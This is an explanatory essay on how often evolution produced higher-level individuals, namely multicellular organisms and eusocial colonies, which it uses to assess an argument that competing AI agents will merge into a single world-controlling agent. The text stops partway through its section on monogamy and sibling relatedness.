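# How Often Evolution Produced Higher-Level Individuals, and What That Implies for Competing AI Agents

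## What is a transition to a higher-level individual?

A cell in an animal's liver cannot live on its own in the wild. Other cells supply its food and oxygen, and when the animal dies, the cell dies too. But its distant ancestors were single-celled organisms that fed and divided by themselves. As the first animals evolved from those ancestors, cells that could reproduce alone became parts of a body that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call this kind of change a transition in individuality (a transition, for short), and the resulting body is a higher-level individual.

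Transitions have happened at other scales too. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply animal and plant cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and can now multiply only inside a cell. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) points out that in the most specialised termites, the queen cannot reproduce without her workers. Such a colony is a higher-level individual made of animals, which are made of cells, which contain mitochondria. Biologists study transitions mainly to explain how life came to be nested in this way. Some people also use this history to argue that competing AI agents will end up merged into one.

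### The standard list

Most of the modern literature starts from *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. The table gives their list, and its last column shows how many of eight such lists include each event. *What are the major transitions?* (Herron, 2021) compared these eight lists, which date from 1974 onwards and include Herron's own.

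| Before | After | Lists (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Sets of molecules inside compartments, the forerunners of cells | 7 |
| Separate genes | Genes joined in chromosomes | 6 |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme, and a genetic code linking them | 2 |
| Prokaryotes (bacteria and similar simple cells) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus and, usually, mitochondria) | 8 |
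| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | 3 |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | Animals, plants and fungi | 8 |
| Solitary animals | Eusocial colonies, in which some members breed and others help to raise the breeders' young | 8 |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | 3 |

The low scores all arise because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used two definitions of a transition at once. Under the first, a transition is a change in how organisms store and pass on information, which includes the genetic code and language. Under the second, units that replicated independently before the transition "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" after it. The eukaryotic cell, the animal body and the termite colony fit the second definition, but the genetic code and language do not, because neither turned free-living units into parts of something bigger.

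Many later authors kept only the second definition. Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective*, excludes the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex and language, partly because "the way information is transmitted" is an unclear notion and partly because a general theory of transitions can succeed only if the events resemble one another. Herron makes a similar case and adds that a consistent definition brings in neglected events, giving biologists a larger sample to generalise from. One such event is the origin of plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. Plastids too descend from bacteria that once lived alone.

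*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) still uses the double definition. It drops sex from the list and adds plastids, but keeps the genetic code and language, on the ground that new individuals and new kinds of inheritance tend to arise together. The argument has some merit. When a liver cell divides, it has to produce more liver cells, so an animal body needs a way for cells to pass on which genes are switched on, as well as the genes themselves. That link is a reason to study the two together, but a poor reason to count them as one thing. Anyone who wants to know how often independent organisms have merged needs the narrower definition.

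### From group to individual

West and colleagues divide a transition into two stages: organisms form a cooperative group, and then the group itself becomes an individual. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, keeps both stages and adds one between them, in which the group has formed and has to hold together.

The first stage requires some benefit from being together. A clump of cells is harder for a predator to eat than a single cell. Insects that stay at the nest can defend it, or keep feeding the young if a parent dies. In the second stage, the members take on different tasks and evolve signals to coordinate them. They may specialise so far that they can no longer do anything else. Some volvocine algae, a group of green algae, show an early version of this specialisation. Large cells in the colony reproduce while small ones beat their whip-like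 tails to keep it afloat. The order changes when the partners belong to different species, because a bacterium and its host, for example, already do different things before they meet.

The second stage is complete when the members depend on one another so heavily that none can reproduce outside the group, and there is so little conflict inside the group that a biologist can ignore it. Here, two members are in conflict when the behaviour that would best spread one's genes differs from the behaviour that would best spread the other's, whether or not they ever fight.

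A group can meet either condition without the other. Social aphids have almost no conflict, but their breeders can reproduce without the soldiers that defend them. *Melipona* bees do depend on each other, but 5 to 14 percent of individuals compete to become queens when the colony would do better with more workers. West and colleagues count neither as a completed transition.

A transition can also be defined by the level at which natural selection acts. Selection needs a population whose members vary in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and whose reproductive success is heritable. Individual amoebas form such a population. So do polar bears, but the cells inside each bear hardly do. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines a transition as the shift from the amoeba's situation to the polar bear's, but concedes that a complete absence of selection among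 the parts is an idealisation that real organisms almost never reach. In cancer, for example, selection acts among the cells of an animal's body. Most tumours die with the animal, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass from one animal to the next and have evolved for many generations as separate lineages.

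The point at which a transition is complete is therefore partly a matter of convention. Herron treats individuality as a matter of degree and any cut-off as arbitrary. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma, whose framework Bourke summarises, places the transition at the point when the helpers' bodies commit them irreversibly to helping, as when a young ant develops into a worker that can never mate. He treats whatever evolves later as elaboration. The choice of definition affects how many transitions are counted. Boomsma's definition excludes a wasp colony whose helpers could still mate and take over the nest, however well its members cooperate.

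West and colleagues call a transition "irreversible" if breaking up the group today would stop its members from reproducing. Evolution can still undo such a transition, as it did in some parasites that have lost their mitochondria altogether.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

A liver cell normally leaves no descendants outside the body, and many worker insects never breed. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can preserve genes that make their bearers give up reproduction. The bearers' relatives carry copies of those genes, and helping the relatives can spread the copies.

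Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely than chance two organisms are to share a gene. It is 0 between strangers and 1 between clones. Between a parent and its offspring it is 0.5, and the same goes for full siblings. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping a relative when

*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up.

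If a helper forgoes 2 offspring and its full sister raises 5 more as a result, *rb* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. This is more than 2, so genes for helping spread. If the two are half-sisters, *r* is 0.25 and *rb* is 1.25, so selection works against the same help. Any benefit above 2 is enough between clones, but no benefit is large enough between strangers. Cooperation between strangers has to benefit the helper directly, as it does when unrelated ant queens start a nest together because each is more likely to succeed that way.

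Insect workers mostly face a slightly different choice, between raising their own offspring and raising more of their mother's. Bourke writes the rule for this case with a relatedness term on each side: *b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring). When the mother has mated with one male for life, her young are full siblings, so both relatedness values are 0.5 and cancel, leaving *b* > *c*. A daughter that can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring then spreads more of her genes by staying at home. If the siblings are half-siblings, she has to raise more than twice as many of them as she would offspring.

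Satisfying Hamilton's rule gets a group through the first stage, but not necessarily the second. If the benefit in the half-sister example doubles from 5 to 10, *rb* rises to 2.5 and selection favors helping. But each of the helper's own offspring still counts for as much as four of its half-sister's, so selection also favors producing one of its own whenever that reduces the half-sister's output by fewer than four. Between clones, all offspring count equally, and selection favors a helper's own breeding only if it raises the group's total output. This is why West and colleagues hold that a greater benefit from cooperation cannot by itself make up for low relatedness. The benefit leads members to help, but it doesn't end their conflict over how much.

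### How groups form, and who joins them

A group most reliably achieves high relatedness by growing from a single founder. Clonal groups form when a cell divides and the daughter cells stay together, so *r* is 1 apart from new mutations. An animal body usually grows this way from a single egg cell. Aggregative groups form when separate cells gather, and the standard example is the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. Its cells can live singly for many generations and gather only when conditions turn harsh, to build a fruiting body that helps them disperse. Cells that gather may well be close kin, but they can also be unrelated, which makes conflict possible.

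*Dictyostelium* cells are also facultative members of their group, meaning that they can still live and reproduce alone, whereas a liver cell is an obligate member and cannot. Only obligate membership satisfies the first of the two conditions for a completed transition. Every organism depends on something, so the dependence has to be on other members of the group. A lion, for example, needs zebras to eat, but lions and zebras don't form one individual.

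Transitions also differ in who joins together. The biologist David Queller proposed this distinction in a 1997 review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book, and Queller's talk *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* sets it out in a table. Fraternal transitions unite relatives of the same kind, such as the cells of an animal or the members of an ant colony. The initial advantage comes from numbers. Division of labour comes later, and some members can then give up reproduction altogether because their kin reproduce for them.

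Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners of different kinds. The eukaryotic cell, for example, arose when a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a simple cell from a separate branch of life. The partners benefit from dividing labour from the start, and both continue to reproduce. Because they are unrelated, something other than kinship must limit conflict between them. Queller names mutual dependence, and Szathmáry names fairness in reproduction. A bacterium that passes only from a host to the host's offspring illustrates both, since it can spread to more hosts only if its current host reproduces.

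### The argument about AI agents

Several writers have asked similar questions about AI. Rainey, for example, asks whether humans and AI systems could become parts of one composite individual, and Beren (2026) asks in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* whether human values could survive among many competing AIs. The argument from the history of life to a merger of AI agents has three steps.

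1. Independent units have repeatedly fused into larger individuals. Genes did so in chromosomes, cells in animals and plants, and insects in colonies, and multicellular life alone arose at least sixteen times on the count that Okasha cites, or twenty-five on the one that Clarke cites.
2. Competing AI agents are independent units under similar pressures. They compete for limited resources, the successful ones persist or multiply, and agents that work together can outdo agents that work alone.
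3. AI agents will therefore fuse as well, and the groups they form will fuse in their turn, until only one remains.

The outcome in the third step is a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A singleton need not be a higher-level individual in the biologists' sense, because it may contain many independent agents with goals of their own.

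Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on extrapolating from the growth of human societies from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. The three-step argument also extrapolates from the past, but from a much longer record, about three and a half billion years of evolution.

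## How many times has multicellular life arisen?

The first step of the merger argument relies on a count of either at least sixteen or at least twenty-five origins of multicellular life. Other published counts range from ten to about a hundred. Most of this variation comes from how biologists define multicellular life, whether they count a large and varied group as one origin or many, and what they assume about ancestors that nobody can observe.

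### How biologists count an origin

A trait has an independent origin each time it evolves in a lineage that did not inherit it. Birds and bats both fly, for example, but their last common ancestor did not, so flight has at least two independent origins.

Early multicellular organisms seldom left good fossils, so biologists mostly work backwards from living species, using a method called ancestral-state reconstruction. They build a family tree from gene sequences, note which species at its tips are multicellular, and infer which ancestors at its forks were too. The result can be ambiguous because more than one history may fit the same tree. In the invented tree below, four of the six species are multicellular, and the lineage that enters from the left starts out single-celled.

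```
           ┌── A   multicellular
       ┌───┤
       │   └── B   multicellular
   ┌───┤
   │   └────── C   single-celled
───┤
   │   ┌────── D   single-celled
   └───┤
       │   ┌── E   multicellular
       └───┤
           └── F   multicellular
```

Two different histories would leave living species that look the same. Multicellularity may have arisen twice, once in the ancestor of A and B and once in the ancestor of E and F, and never been lost. Or it may have arisen once, before the first fork, with the lineages leading to C and D each later going back to single cells.

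The simplest rule for choosing between such histories is parsimony, or preferring the one with the fewest changes. Two origins take two changes, and one origin with two losses takes three, so parsimony favors two origins. But this treats gains and losses as equally likely. Likelihood methods estimate a separate rate for each. If the chance of a gain on any one branch is *p* and the chance of a loss is *q*, then two gains have probability *p*² and one gain with two losses has probability *pq*², leaving aside the branches where nothing changes. The single origin is therefore more probable whenever *q*² is larger than *p*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 10, the single origin is ten times as probable as two origins. If both are 1 in 100, two origins are a hundred times as probable as one.

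Some cyanobacteria, which photosynthesize much as plants do, live as single cells and others as filaments. Schirrmeister, Antonelli and Bagheri (2011), in *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*, tested 10,000 candidate evolutionary trees and found that an average of nine changes between the two forms could explain today's species. When they shuffled the species at random, the average rose to twenty, which suggests that closely related species tend to share the same form. Most of those nine changes could be losses of multicellularity rather than origins. In a later reconstruction, *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event*, multicellularity arose once, very early, then disappeared at least five times and returned once or twice. Many cyanobacteria that now live as single cells therefore had multicellular ancestors.

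Across life as a whole, the philosopher Maureen O'Malley observes in *Getting at the basics of multicellularity*, there are fewer known losses of multicellularity than known origins, so it seems harder to lose than to gain. If so, histories with several origins become more plausible. But the count of losses comes largely from the same kind of reconstruction, so it is weak evidence for choosing between histories.

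The count can also change when biologists revise the evolutionary tree. Earlier studies of the volvocine algae used one or a few genes, and several implied that multicellularity arose only once in the group. In *Phylotranscriptomics points to multiple independent origins of multicellularity and cellular differentiation*, Lindsey, Rosenzweig and Herron (2021) built a new tree from many more genes and found that multicellularity arose at least twice, and specialised cells at least four times and possibly six.

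### From sixteen to about a hundred

The count of 16 comes from King's *The Unicellular Ancestry of Animal Development* (2004). King marked the known multicellular groups on a tree of the eukaryotes that Sandra Baldauf had published the year before. An organism counted as multicellular if its cells stick together stably and coordinate their activities. At least 16 separate lineages met this definition.

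The source of the count of twenty-five is less clear. In *The Evolution of Multicellularity*, Grosberg and Strathmann (2007) stated that multicellular organisms had originated "at least 25 times" and printed a version of King's tree next to the claim. Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on multicellularity, call this the figure they have seen cited most often and credit it to King's analysis. But King's article gives 16, and Grosberg and Strathmann cite eight other works for the higher number. Their review also covers bacteria, which King's count leaves out, and this may explain part of the difference.

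Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, give one of the lowest counts, 14 origins in eukaryotes. The count is deliberately low. They needed independent cases for a statistical comparison of how relatedness and environment affect multicellular groups, so they assumed one origin wherever the number within a group was uncertain. They count the fungi once, although they report that fungi probably evolved obligate multicellularity twice. They left out the diatoms, a large group of algae, because the data on them were incomplete.

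A stricter definition also lowers the total. In *The many roads to and from multicellularity* (2019), Niklas and Newman count more than 25 origins if any lasting cluster of cells qualifies, but only 11 if the cells must also signal to one another and the group's form must be heritable. Of those 11, one is in animals, one in slime moulds such as *Dictyostelium*, three in fungi, and six in plants and algae. In *The origins of multicellular organisms* (2013), they used a slightly different strict definition and counted ten, without the slime moulds.

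The count can depend even more on how finely a biologist divides the groups than on the definition. Fisher and colleagues count the chlorophytes, which include most green algae, as one origin, with a likely range of one to four. Umen and Herron (2021), in *Green Algal Models for Multicellularity*, suggest that the green algae alone might well have had "at least 25" origins. Three large classes of green algae each contain multicellular species that descend from different single-celled ancestors, and Umen and Herron suspect many more origins within the classes. They do not list the cases, although Ratcliff and colleagues later repeat the number more firmly. A newer reconstruction, *Cryogenian Origins of Multicellularity in Archaeplastida* (2024), also supports several origins among the chlorophytes but doesn't settle the number.

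Until 2023, nobody had published a full list of multicellular eukaryotes with clear criteria for inclusion. Lamża (2023), in *Diversity of ‘simple’ multicellular eukaryotes*, compiled one and arrived at 45 independent lineages of six types. Two of the types are familiar: cells that stay together after dividing, as in animals, and separate cells that gather into a fruiting body, as in slime moulds. The other four are less so:

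- Some early-branching fungi and fungus-like organisms grow as a body with many nuclei and then wall off parts of it.
- Certain parasites that live inside other cells form a mass with many nuclei, which splits into a multicellular structure for reproduction.
- Another group of parasites produces new cells inside existing ones.
- Some amoebae join into loose networks.

Biologists know too little about many other candidates to place them on the evolutionary tree, so Lamża expects the true number of origins to be close to a hundred.

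In *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity*, Gavrilov-Zimin (2023) estimates that multicellularity arose at least 50 times in eukaryotes and several dozen more times in prokaryotes. The paper counts an organism as multicellular only if it must grow into a multicellular body before it can reproduce, and if its single-celled stages, such as spores and eggs, cannot feed or multiply by themselves. *Dictyostelium* and many colonial algae do not meet these criteria. The criteria are stricter than Lamża's, yet the total is higher, apparently because so many small filamentous algae and fungi meet them.

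| Source | What qualifies | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| Niklas and Newman | Eukaryotes with signalling between cells and a heritable form | 11 |
| Fisher and colleagues | Eukaryotes, with one origin per group where the number is uncertain | At least 14 |
| King | Eukaryotes with stable, coordinated groups of cells | At least 16 |
| Grosberg and Strathmann | Multicellular organisms, apparently including bacteria | At least 25 |
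| Umen and Herron | Green algae only | Perhaps 25 or more |
| Lamża | Eukaryotes of six types | 45 listed, probably close to 100 |
| Gavrilov-Zimin | Organisms that must be multicellular to reproduce | At least 50 in eukaryotes, plus several dozen in prokaryotes |

Lamża's list is the best guide to how many eukaryotic lineages have formed groups of cells of any kind, because other biologists can check each entry. The merger argument depends on a narrower count, of lineages whose cells can no longer live alone. Of the 14 lineages that Fisher and colleagues compared, only seven evolved obligate multicellularity. They think it unlikely that they missed any, since obligately multicellular species tend to be large and well studied. Gavrilov-Zimin uses much the same criterion and counts at least 50. Many of the organisms that meet it, however, are small algae that are easy to overlook. Seven is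 too low, if only because it counts the two fungal origins as one. Gavrilov-Zimin calls 50 "only a very approximate minimum estimate". The evidence supports only a rough range, from about ten to several dozen.

### Complex bodies

Most of these origins produced only simple multicellularity, meaning filaments, balls or sheets of similar cells. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Phylogenetic Distribution of Multicellular Organisms* gives the example of *Prasiola*, a green alga that grows on tree trunks as a blade one cell thick. The cells in simple forms like this stick together but communicate little. Most or all of them can still reproduce, so the group loses little when one dies. Many such organisms are cooperative groups that have not become individuals under the two conditions West and colleagues set for a completed transition.

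Complex multicellularity means a three-dimensional body with different tissues. In 2003, Szathmáry and the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert counted only animals, fungi and plants as having it, and remarked that three successes were few for such a long history of life. Grosberg and Strathmann reply that three is almost certainly an undercount, because red and brown algae evolved complex bodies separately from land plants. Adding them makes five groups. Many biologists also count two origins within the fungi, one in the ascomycetes, which include morels, and one in the basidiomycetes, which include most mushrooms. That brings the total to six, and Macmillan's textbook figure *Complex multicellularity within the eukaryotic tree of life* also shows at least six.

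The number can be much higher, depending on how fungi are counted. Most fungi grow as fine branching threads, but complex structures such as mushrooms appear in scattered lineages whose relatives have only threads. If each appearance is a separate origin, fungi account for 8 to 11 origins, according to a 2018 review by László Nagy and colleagues that Ratcliff and colleagues cite. Adding animals, land plants, red algae and brown algae brings the total to between 12 and 15.

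The fungi present the same ambiguity as the six-species tree, on a larger scale. The same scattered pattern could have arisen if an early fungus had a complex body and many of its descendant lineages lost it. The fungi that have complex bodies also build them with the same sets of genes, which would fit a single origin. The title of a review by Nagy and colleagues ends with the question "evolutionary convergence, single origin, or both?"

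Even if all 11 fungal origins are real, they are not 11 transitions in individuality, because each started from a fungus that was already multicellular. Similarly, according to Gavrilov-Zimin, bodies that develop from an embryo probably arose several times among the red and brown algae, from ancestors that already grew as filaments. The number of complex origins therefore measures how often multicellular organisms became more complex, not how often free-living cells became parts of a larger organism.

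### Is "multicellular" one kind of thing?

Every count so far includes organisms that may have little in common. O'Malley argues that "multicellular" covers so many different arrangements that there is unlikely to be a single explanation of how multicellularity evolved.

O'Malley sorts multicellular life by how groups form, whether members can live alone, and whether the trigger for grouping is internal or environmental. All eight combinations have living examples. Clonal groups, whose cells stay together after dividing, are often obligate, meaning their members cannot live alone. But choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, form facultative clonal colonies, whose members can. In some species, the cells stay together only when they detect certain bacteria. Aggregative groups, which form when separate cells come together, are usually facultative, but some methane-producing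 archaea appear to live in obligate aggregations. Some magnetotactic bacteria, which navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, fit neither pattern. They exist only as clusters, their cells cannot survive alone, and one cluster reproduces by giving rise to another.

Choanoflagellates, filastereans and ichthyosporeans are among the closest relatives of animals, yet each group becomes multicellular in a different way. Filasterean cells gather together, while ichthyosporeans grow as one cell with many nuclei and then divide it into many cells.

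The ichthyosporean route is a particular problem for the merger argument because one large cell divides itself up, so the resulting cells were never independent organisms that joined together. Fungal threads that form by walling off parts of a many-nucleated body raise the same problem. A biologist can still count both cases as transitions, because the cells' distant ancestors were free-living single cells and the new cells are parts of a larger whole. But these cases provide little evidence about what happens when separate competitors meet.

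The objection may matter less for the benefits of size than for conflict among the cells. A clump too big for a predator to swallow protects its cells however it formed, so the benefits of size may be comparable across all the types. But conflict depends heavily on whether the cells descend from a single cell.

If O'Malley is right, Lamża's 45 lineages can still be counted, because each did evolve a way for cells to live joined together, whether or not they all did so for the same reason. Using the total as a sample becomes doubtful, however. Ratcliff and colleagues describe each origin as a "replicate natural experiment", but the 45 origins are of six types, so they do not all repeat the same experiment. Anyone estimating how readily a transition happens would have to compare similar cases, such as only lineages whose cells stay together after dividing, and would have fewer of them to work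 with.

O'Malley also criticises the ranking of organisms from simple to complex. Biologists usually rank them by the number of cell types, which favours animals. Ranking them by the complexity of their life cycles would place many animals very low and a huge range of mostly single-celled organisms high. The distinction between simple and complex multicellularity therefore describes kinds of body and isn't a general measure of evolutionary success.

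Multicellular groups differ widely in how many cell types their bodies have. Fisher and colleagues give the average number for each of 13 groups. Eight of them, including the slime moulds, ciliates and choanoflagellates, average 2.5 or fewer. The other five are brown algae with 6.9, fungi with 7, red algae with 10.8, plants with 22.2 and animals with 101.6. Biologists usually call these five groups complex, and no group falls between 2.5 and 6.9. The fungal average comes from only three species and is probably too low.

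### Many simple forms, few complex ones

Simple multicellularity is common, and laboratory experiments suggest that it evolves easily. In one experiment described by Grosberg and Strathmann, biologists kept the single-celled alga *Chlorella vulgaris* with a predator that swallows its prey whole. Within 100 generations, the alga had repeatedly evolved stable colonies that the predator could hardly ever eat, and the colonies persisted after the biologists removed the predator. If colonies can evolve this quickly, many colonial lineages have probably arisen in nature and died out. Reconstructions based on living species cannot detect those lineages, so the totals for simple forms are minimums.

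Complex multicellularity is rare. By the usual count, it appears in five or six groups, all of them eukaryotes. That number is unlikely to rise much outside the fungi, because large organisms are hard to miss. Bacteria formed multicellular groups some 600 million to a billion years before eukaryotes did, but none has evolved a complex body. Ratcliff and colleagues report that biologists still have no widely accepted explanation for this.

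## How many times have colonies with sterile workers arisen?

The merger argument's next example, after cells in bodies, is insects in colonies. In a honeybee colony, the queen lays the eggs, and thousands of workers that can never mate feed the young. In many other bees and wasps, a helper can leave to start its own nest or take over when the breeder dies. All these colonies are eusocial, but only those whose workers are sterile and differ in body from the breeders are superorganisms. Animals have become eusocial a few dozen times, but superorganisms have arisen only about six or seven times.

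### Sixteen origins, nineteen or six

Bonifacii, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence That Haplodiploidy Favours the Evolution of Eusociality*, reconstructed the history of social life on a tree of 5,678 insect species. (That figure is from the published abstract. The University of Oxford's news item about the study, *How insects’ sex is determined is unlikely to be what makes them so social*, gives 5,159.) They got a different count with each of three definitions.

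| What qualifies | Wasps, ants and bees | Other insects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some members breed and others help | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Members also become fixed in a caste before they mature | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Queens and workers also differ in body and cannot reproduce without each other | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Requiring fixed castes excludes some species but raises the total from 16 to 19. The total can rise because it counts origins, which are changes on branches of the evolutionary tree, and one branch can split many times after a change. Suppose an ancestor began to live in colonies without castes, and three of its descendant lineages later evolved castes separately. That is one origin under the broad definition and three under the caste definition.

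Da Silva (2021), in *Life History and the Transitions to Eusociality in the Hymenoptera*, infers a single origin of eusociality in the common ancestor of three groups of vespid wasps: paper wasps, hornets and yellowjackets. Advanced colonies, with distinct queens and workers, evolved later in the ancestor of the hornets and yellowjackets. Some paper wasps that start their nests in swarms arguably have advanced colonies too. If they count, advanced colonies evolved twice among the descendants of that one eusocial ancestor.

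Mistakes in the data can also add false origins. If a biologist wrongly records castes in one species whose relatives all lack them, the reconstruction will include an origin that never happened. Bonifacii and colleagues suspect that such errors inflate their count of caste origins, because castes are hard to score reliably.

The count of six matters most for the merger argument because it is based on the test of mutual dependence that West and colleagues set for a completed transition. Four of the six origins are among the wasps, ants and bees, one is in the termites, and one in the ambrosia beetles, which live in tunnels in wood.

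The count of obligate origins also varies less between studies. For wasps, ants and bees alone, da Silva (2021) counts at least 16 origins of eusociality, including one in the ants, while Bonifacii and colleagues count nine on their broad definition. But da Silva's count of five origins of obligate eusociality is close to their four. Much of the disagreement about the broad count comes from groups that have switched in and out of eusociality. In one group of sweat bees, da Silva compared a history with a single origin to one with several. The history with several origins fitted better by 0.89 on a scale where da Silva treats 2 as the smallest meaningful difference, so the data barely distinguish them.

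### Shrimps, mole-rats and aphids

Eusociality has also evolved outside the insects, including in shrimps that live inside sponges. Chak, Baeza and Barden (2020), in *Eusociality Shapes Convergent Patterns of Molecular Evolution across Mitochondrial Genomes of Snapping Shrimps*, describe snapping shrimps of the genus *Synalpheus* as the only sea animals known to be eusocial. A colony has one or a few queens and up to several hundred workers, which help defend the sponge in the few species that biologists have watched. According to *The complete mitochondrial genome of the eusocial sponge-dwelling snapping shrimp Synalpheus microneptunus*, at least nine species are eusocial, and eusociality evolved at least four times among them, all in a lineage that diversified only 5 to 7 million years ago. The workers are not sterile, however. Mole-rats became eusocial twice, and a naked mole-rat worker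 can also start breeding if the queen dies.

Aphids are the largest source of uncertainty in this count. Joshi and Wiens (2023), in *Does haplodiploidy help drive the evolution of insect eusociality?*, cite estimates of six to nine origins in aphids, while William Hughes and three colleagues listed about 17 in 2008. The difference doesn't affect the count of superorganisms, because aphid breeders can manage without their soldiers.

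| Group | Origins of eusociality | Origins of superorganisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wasps, ants and bees | 9 to 16 | 4 or 5 |
| Termites | 1 | 1 |
| Ambrosia beetles | At least 1 | 1 |
| Thrips | At least 1 | 0 |
| Aphids | 6 to 17 | 0 |
| Snapping shrimps | At least 4 | 0 |
| Mole-rats | 2 | 0 |
| Total | About 24 to 42 | 6 or 7 |

Published totals are often lower. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* gives about 10 to 20 origins of eusociality, and *Risk management of solitary and eusocial reproduction* (Fu, Kocher and Nowak, 2014) gives perhaps 20 to 25 for all animals.

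### Haplodiploidy and the problem of counting one cause many times

Wasps, ants and bees make up only 6 to 8 percent of insect diversity, yet by most counts they became eusocial more often than any other group. Hamilton thought the way their sex is determined might explain this. In these insects, females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, a system called haplodiploidy. A male therefore has only one copy of each gene and passes the same genes to every daughter. Full sisters share all of the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those they get from their mother, so their relatedness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A female's relatedness to her own daughter is only 0.5, so, other things being equal, she would spread more of her genes by raising a sister than a daughter.

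But her relatedness to a brother is only 0.25, so if she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, the average is 0.5, the same as for her own young. She could raise mostly sisters instead, but *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis* (Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen, 2019) explains why this advantage seems to disappear once many helpers do it. Suppose the population reaches three females for every male. The average male then has three times as many offspring as the average female, so a brother is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, the same as a sister. Her own young are also worth 0.75 on average if she has three daughters (0.5 each) for every son (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

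In later models, haplodiploidy regains some advantage under certain conditions. Da Silva (2022), in *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera*, calculates that in one such case a worker needs to provide 30 percent less help for helping to evolve. Under other conditions haplodiploidy makes helping less likely to evolve, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether it mattered.

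Evidence from living insects seemed more promising. Joshi and Wiens compared 874 families of insects and their close relatives. Two of their three statistical tests linked haplodiploidy to eusociality, but the third, phylogenetic logistic regression, found no significant link. The regression also showed a link when they recoded aphids and termites, which are eusocial but not haplodiploid, as non-eusocial. They called the overall support mixed. *Eusociality evolved at a much higher rate in haplodiploid insects* (Suresh and Linksvayer, 2025) used a species-level tree and found that haplodiploid lineages became eusocial at 15 to 100 times the rate of other lineages.

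These results may suffer from pseudoreplication, the mistake of treating repeated observations of one case as if they were separate cases. Suppose a farmer fertilises one field, leaves the next one unfertilised and measures a hundred plants in each. If the fertilised plants are taller, the cause may be the fertiliser, better soil or more sun. Measuring more plants would not show which, because the farmer has still fertilised only one field.

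Haplodiploidy arose once, at the base of the wasps, ants and bees, and every origin of eusociality in the group came later, in lineages that had inherited it. Members of the group also tend to share other features that could have encouraged colonies, including parental care, monogamy and a powerful sting. Joshi and Wiens acknowledged that treating the repeated origins as independent evidence might be pseudoreplication, but thought other methods would give equally mixed results.

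Bonifacii and colleagues counted origins of haplodiploidy instead, and found ten across the insects. They paired each haplodiploid group with a closely related diploid group, in which both sexes develop from fertilised eggs and keep both parents' genes. For example, they paired wasps, ants and bees with butterflies and moths. They compared the share of eusocial species within each pair. The share did not differ in six pairs. It was larger in the haplodiploid group in three pairs and in the diploid group in one. Four tosses of a fair coin produce at least three heads 5 times in 16, so a three-to-one result is weak evidence that either system favours eusociality.

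A narrower definition of haplodiploidy, which leaves out species whose males start with their father's genes and later discard them, reduces the ten pairs to five. Three of those differ, all in the direction Hamilton expected, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

The team also found no effect of haplodiploidy in its regressions. It then fitted models in which an unobserved factor could speed up or slow down the evolution of eusociality in different parts of the tree. In five of six combinations of definitions, the best model included no effect of haplodiploidy. The exception combined fixed castes with the narrower definition of haplodiploidy, and the results for fixed castes became unstable when the team randomly reclassified 10 percent of the species in socially variable groups.

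Bonifacii and colleagues call their study "a decisive negative test", which is too strong by their own calculation. If haplodiploid groups came out ahead three times out of four, detecting the pattern with 80 percent probability would take about 30 pairs that differ, and there are only four among the insects. The study shows that the earlier evidence was much weaker than it looked, but a moderate effect remains possible.

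The count of eusocial origins has the same weakness when used as evidence for a general tendency to merge. Nine of the sixteen origins under the broad definition happened in one group of insects that share many features. These were separate events, but we can learn little from them about how often animals without those features would form colonies.

### Monogamy

Lifetime monogamy, one of the shared features, has better support than haplodiploidy as an explanation. According to Boomsma's monogamy hypothesis, eusociality with committed workers evolves where a mother mates with a single male for life, because a helper is then as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring.

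Relatedness falls as the mother takes more mates. Any two of her young have a relatedness of 0.25 through her, plus another 0.25 if they also have the same father. If *k* males father equal shares of a large brood, two young have the same father with probability 1/*k*, so their average relatedness is

*r* = 0.25 + 0.25/*k*

The same formula holds under haplodiploidy when a helper raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers. By Hamilton's rule, a helper must raise 0.5/*r* siblings for each offspring it gives up.

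| Fathers | Average relatedness between siblings | Siblings needed per offspring given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | More than 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.3 | More than 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.275 | More than 1.82 |

With very many fathers, nearly all the young are half-siblings, and the number needed approaches 2.

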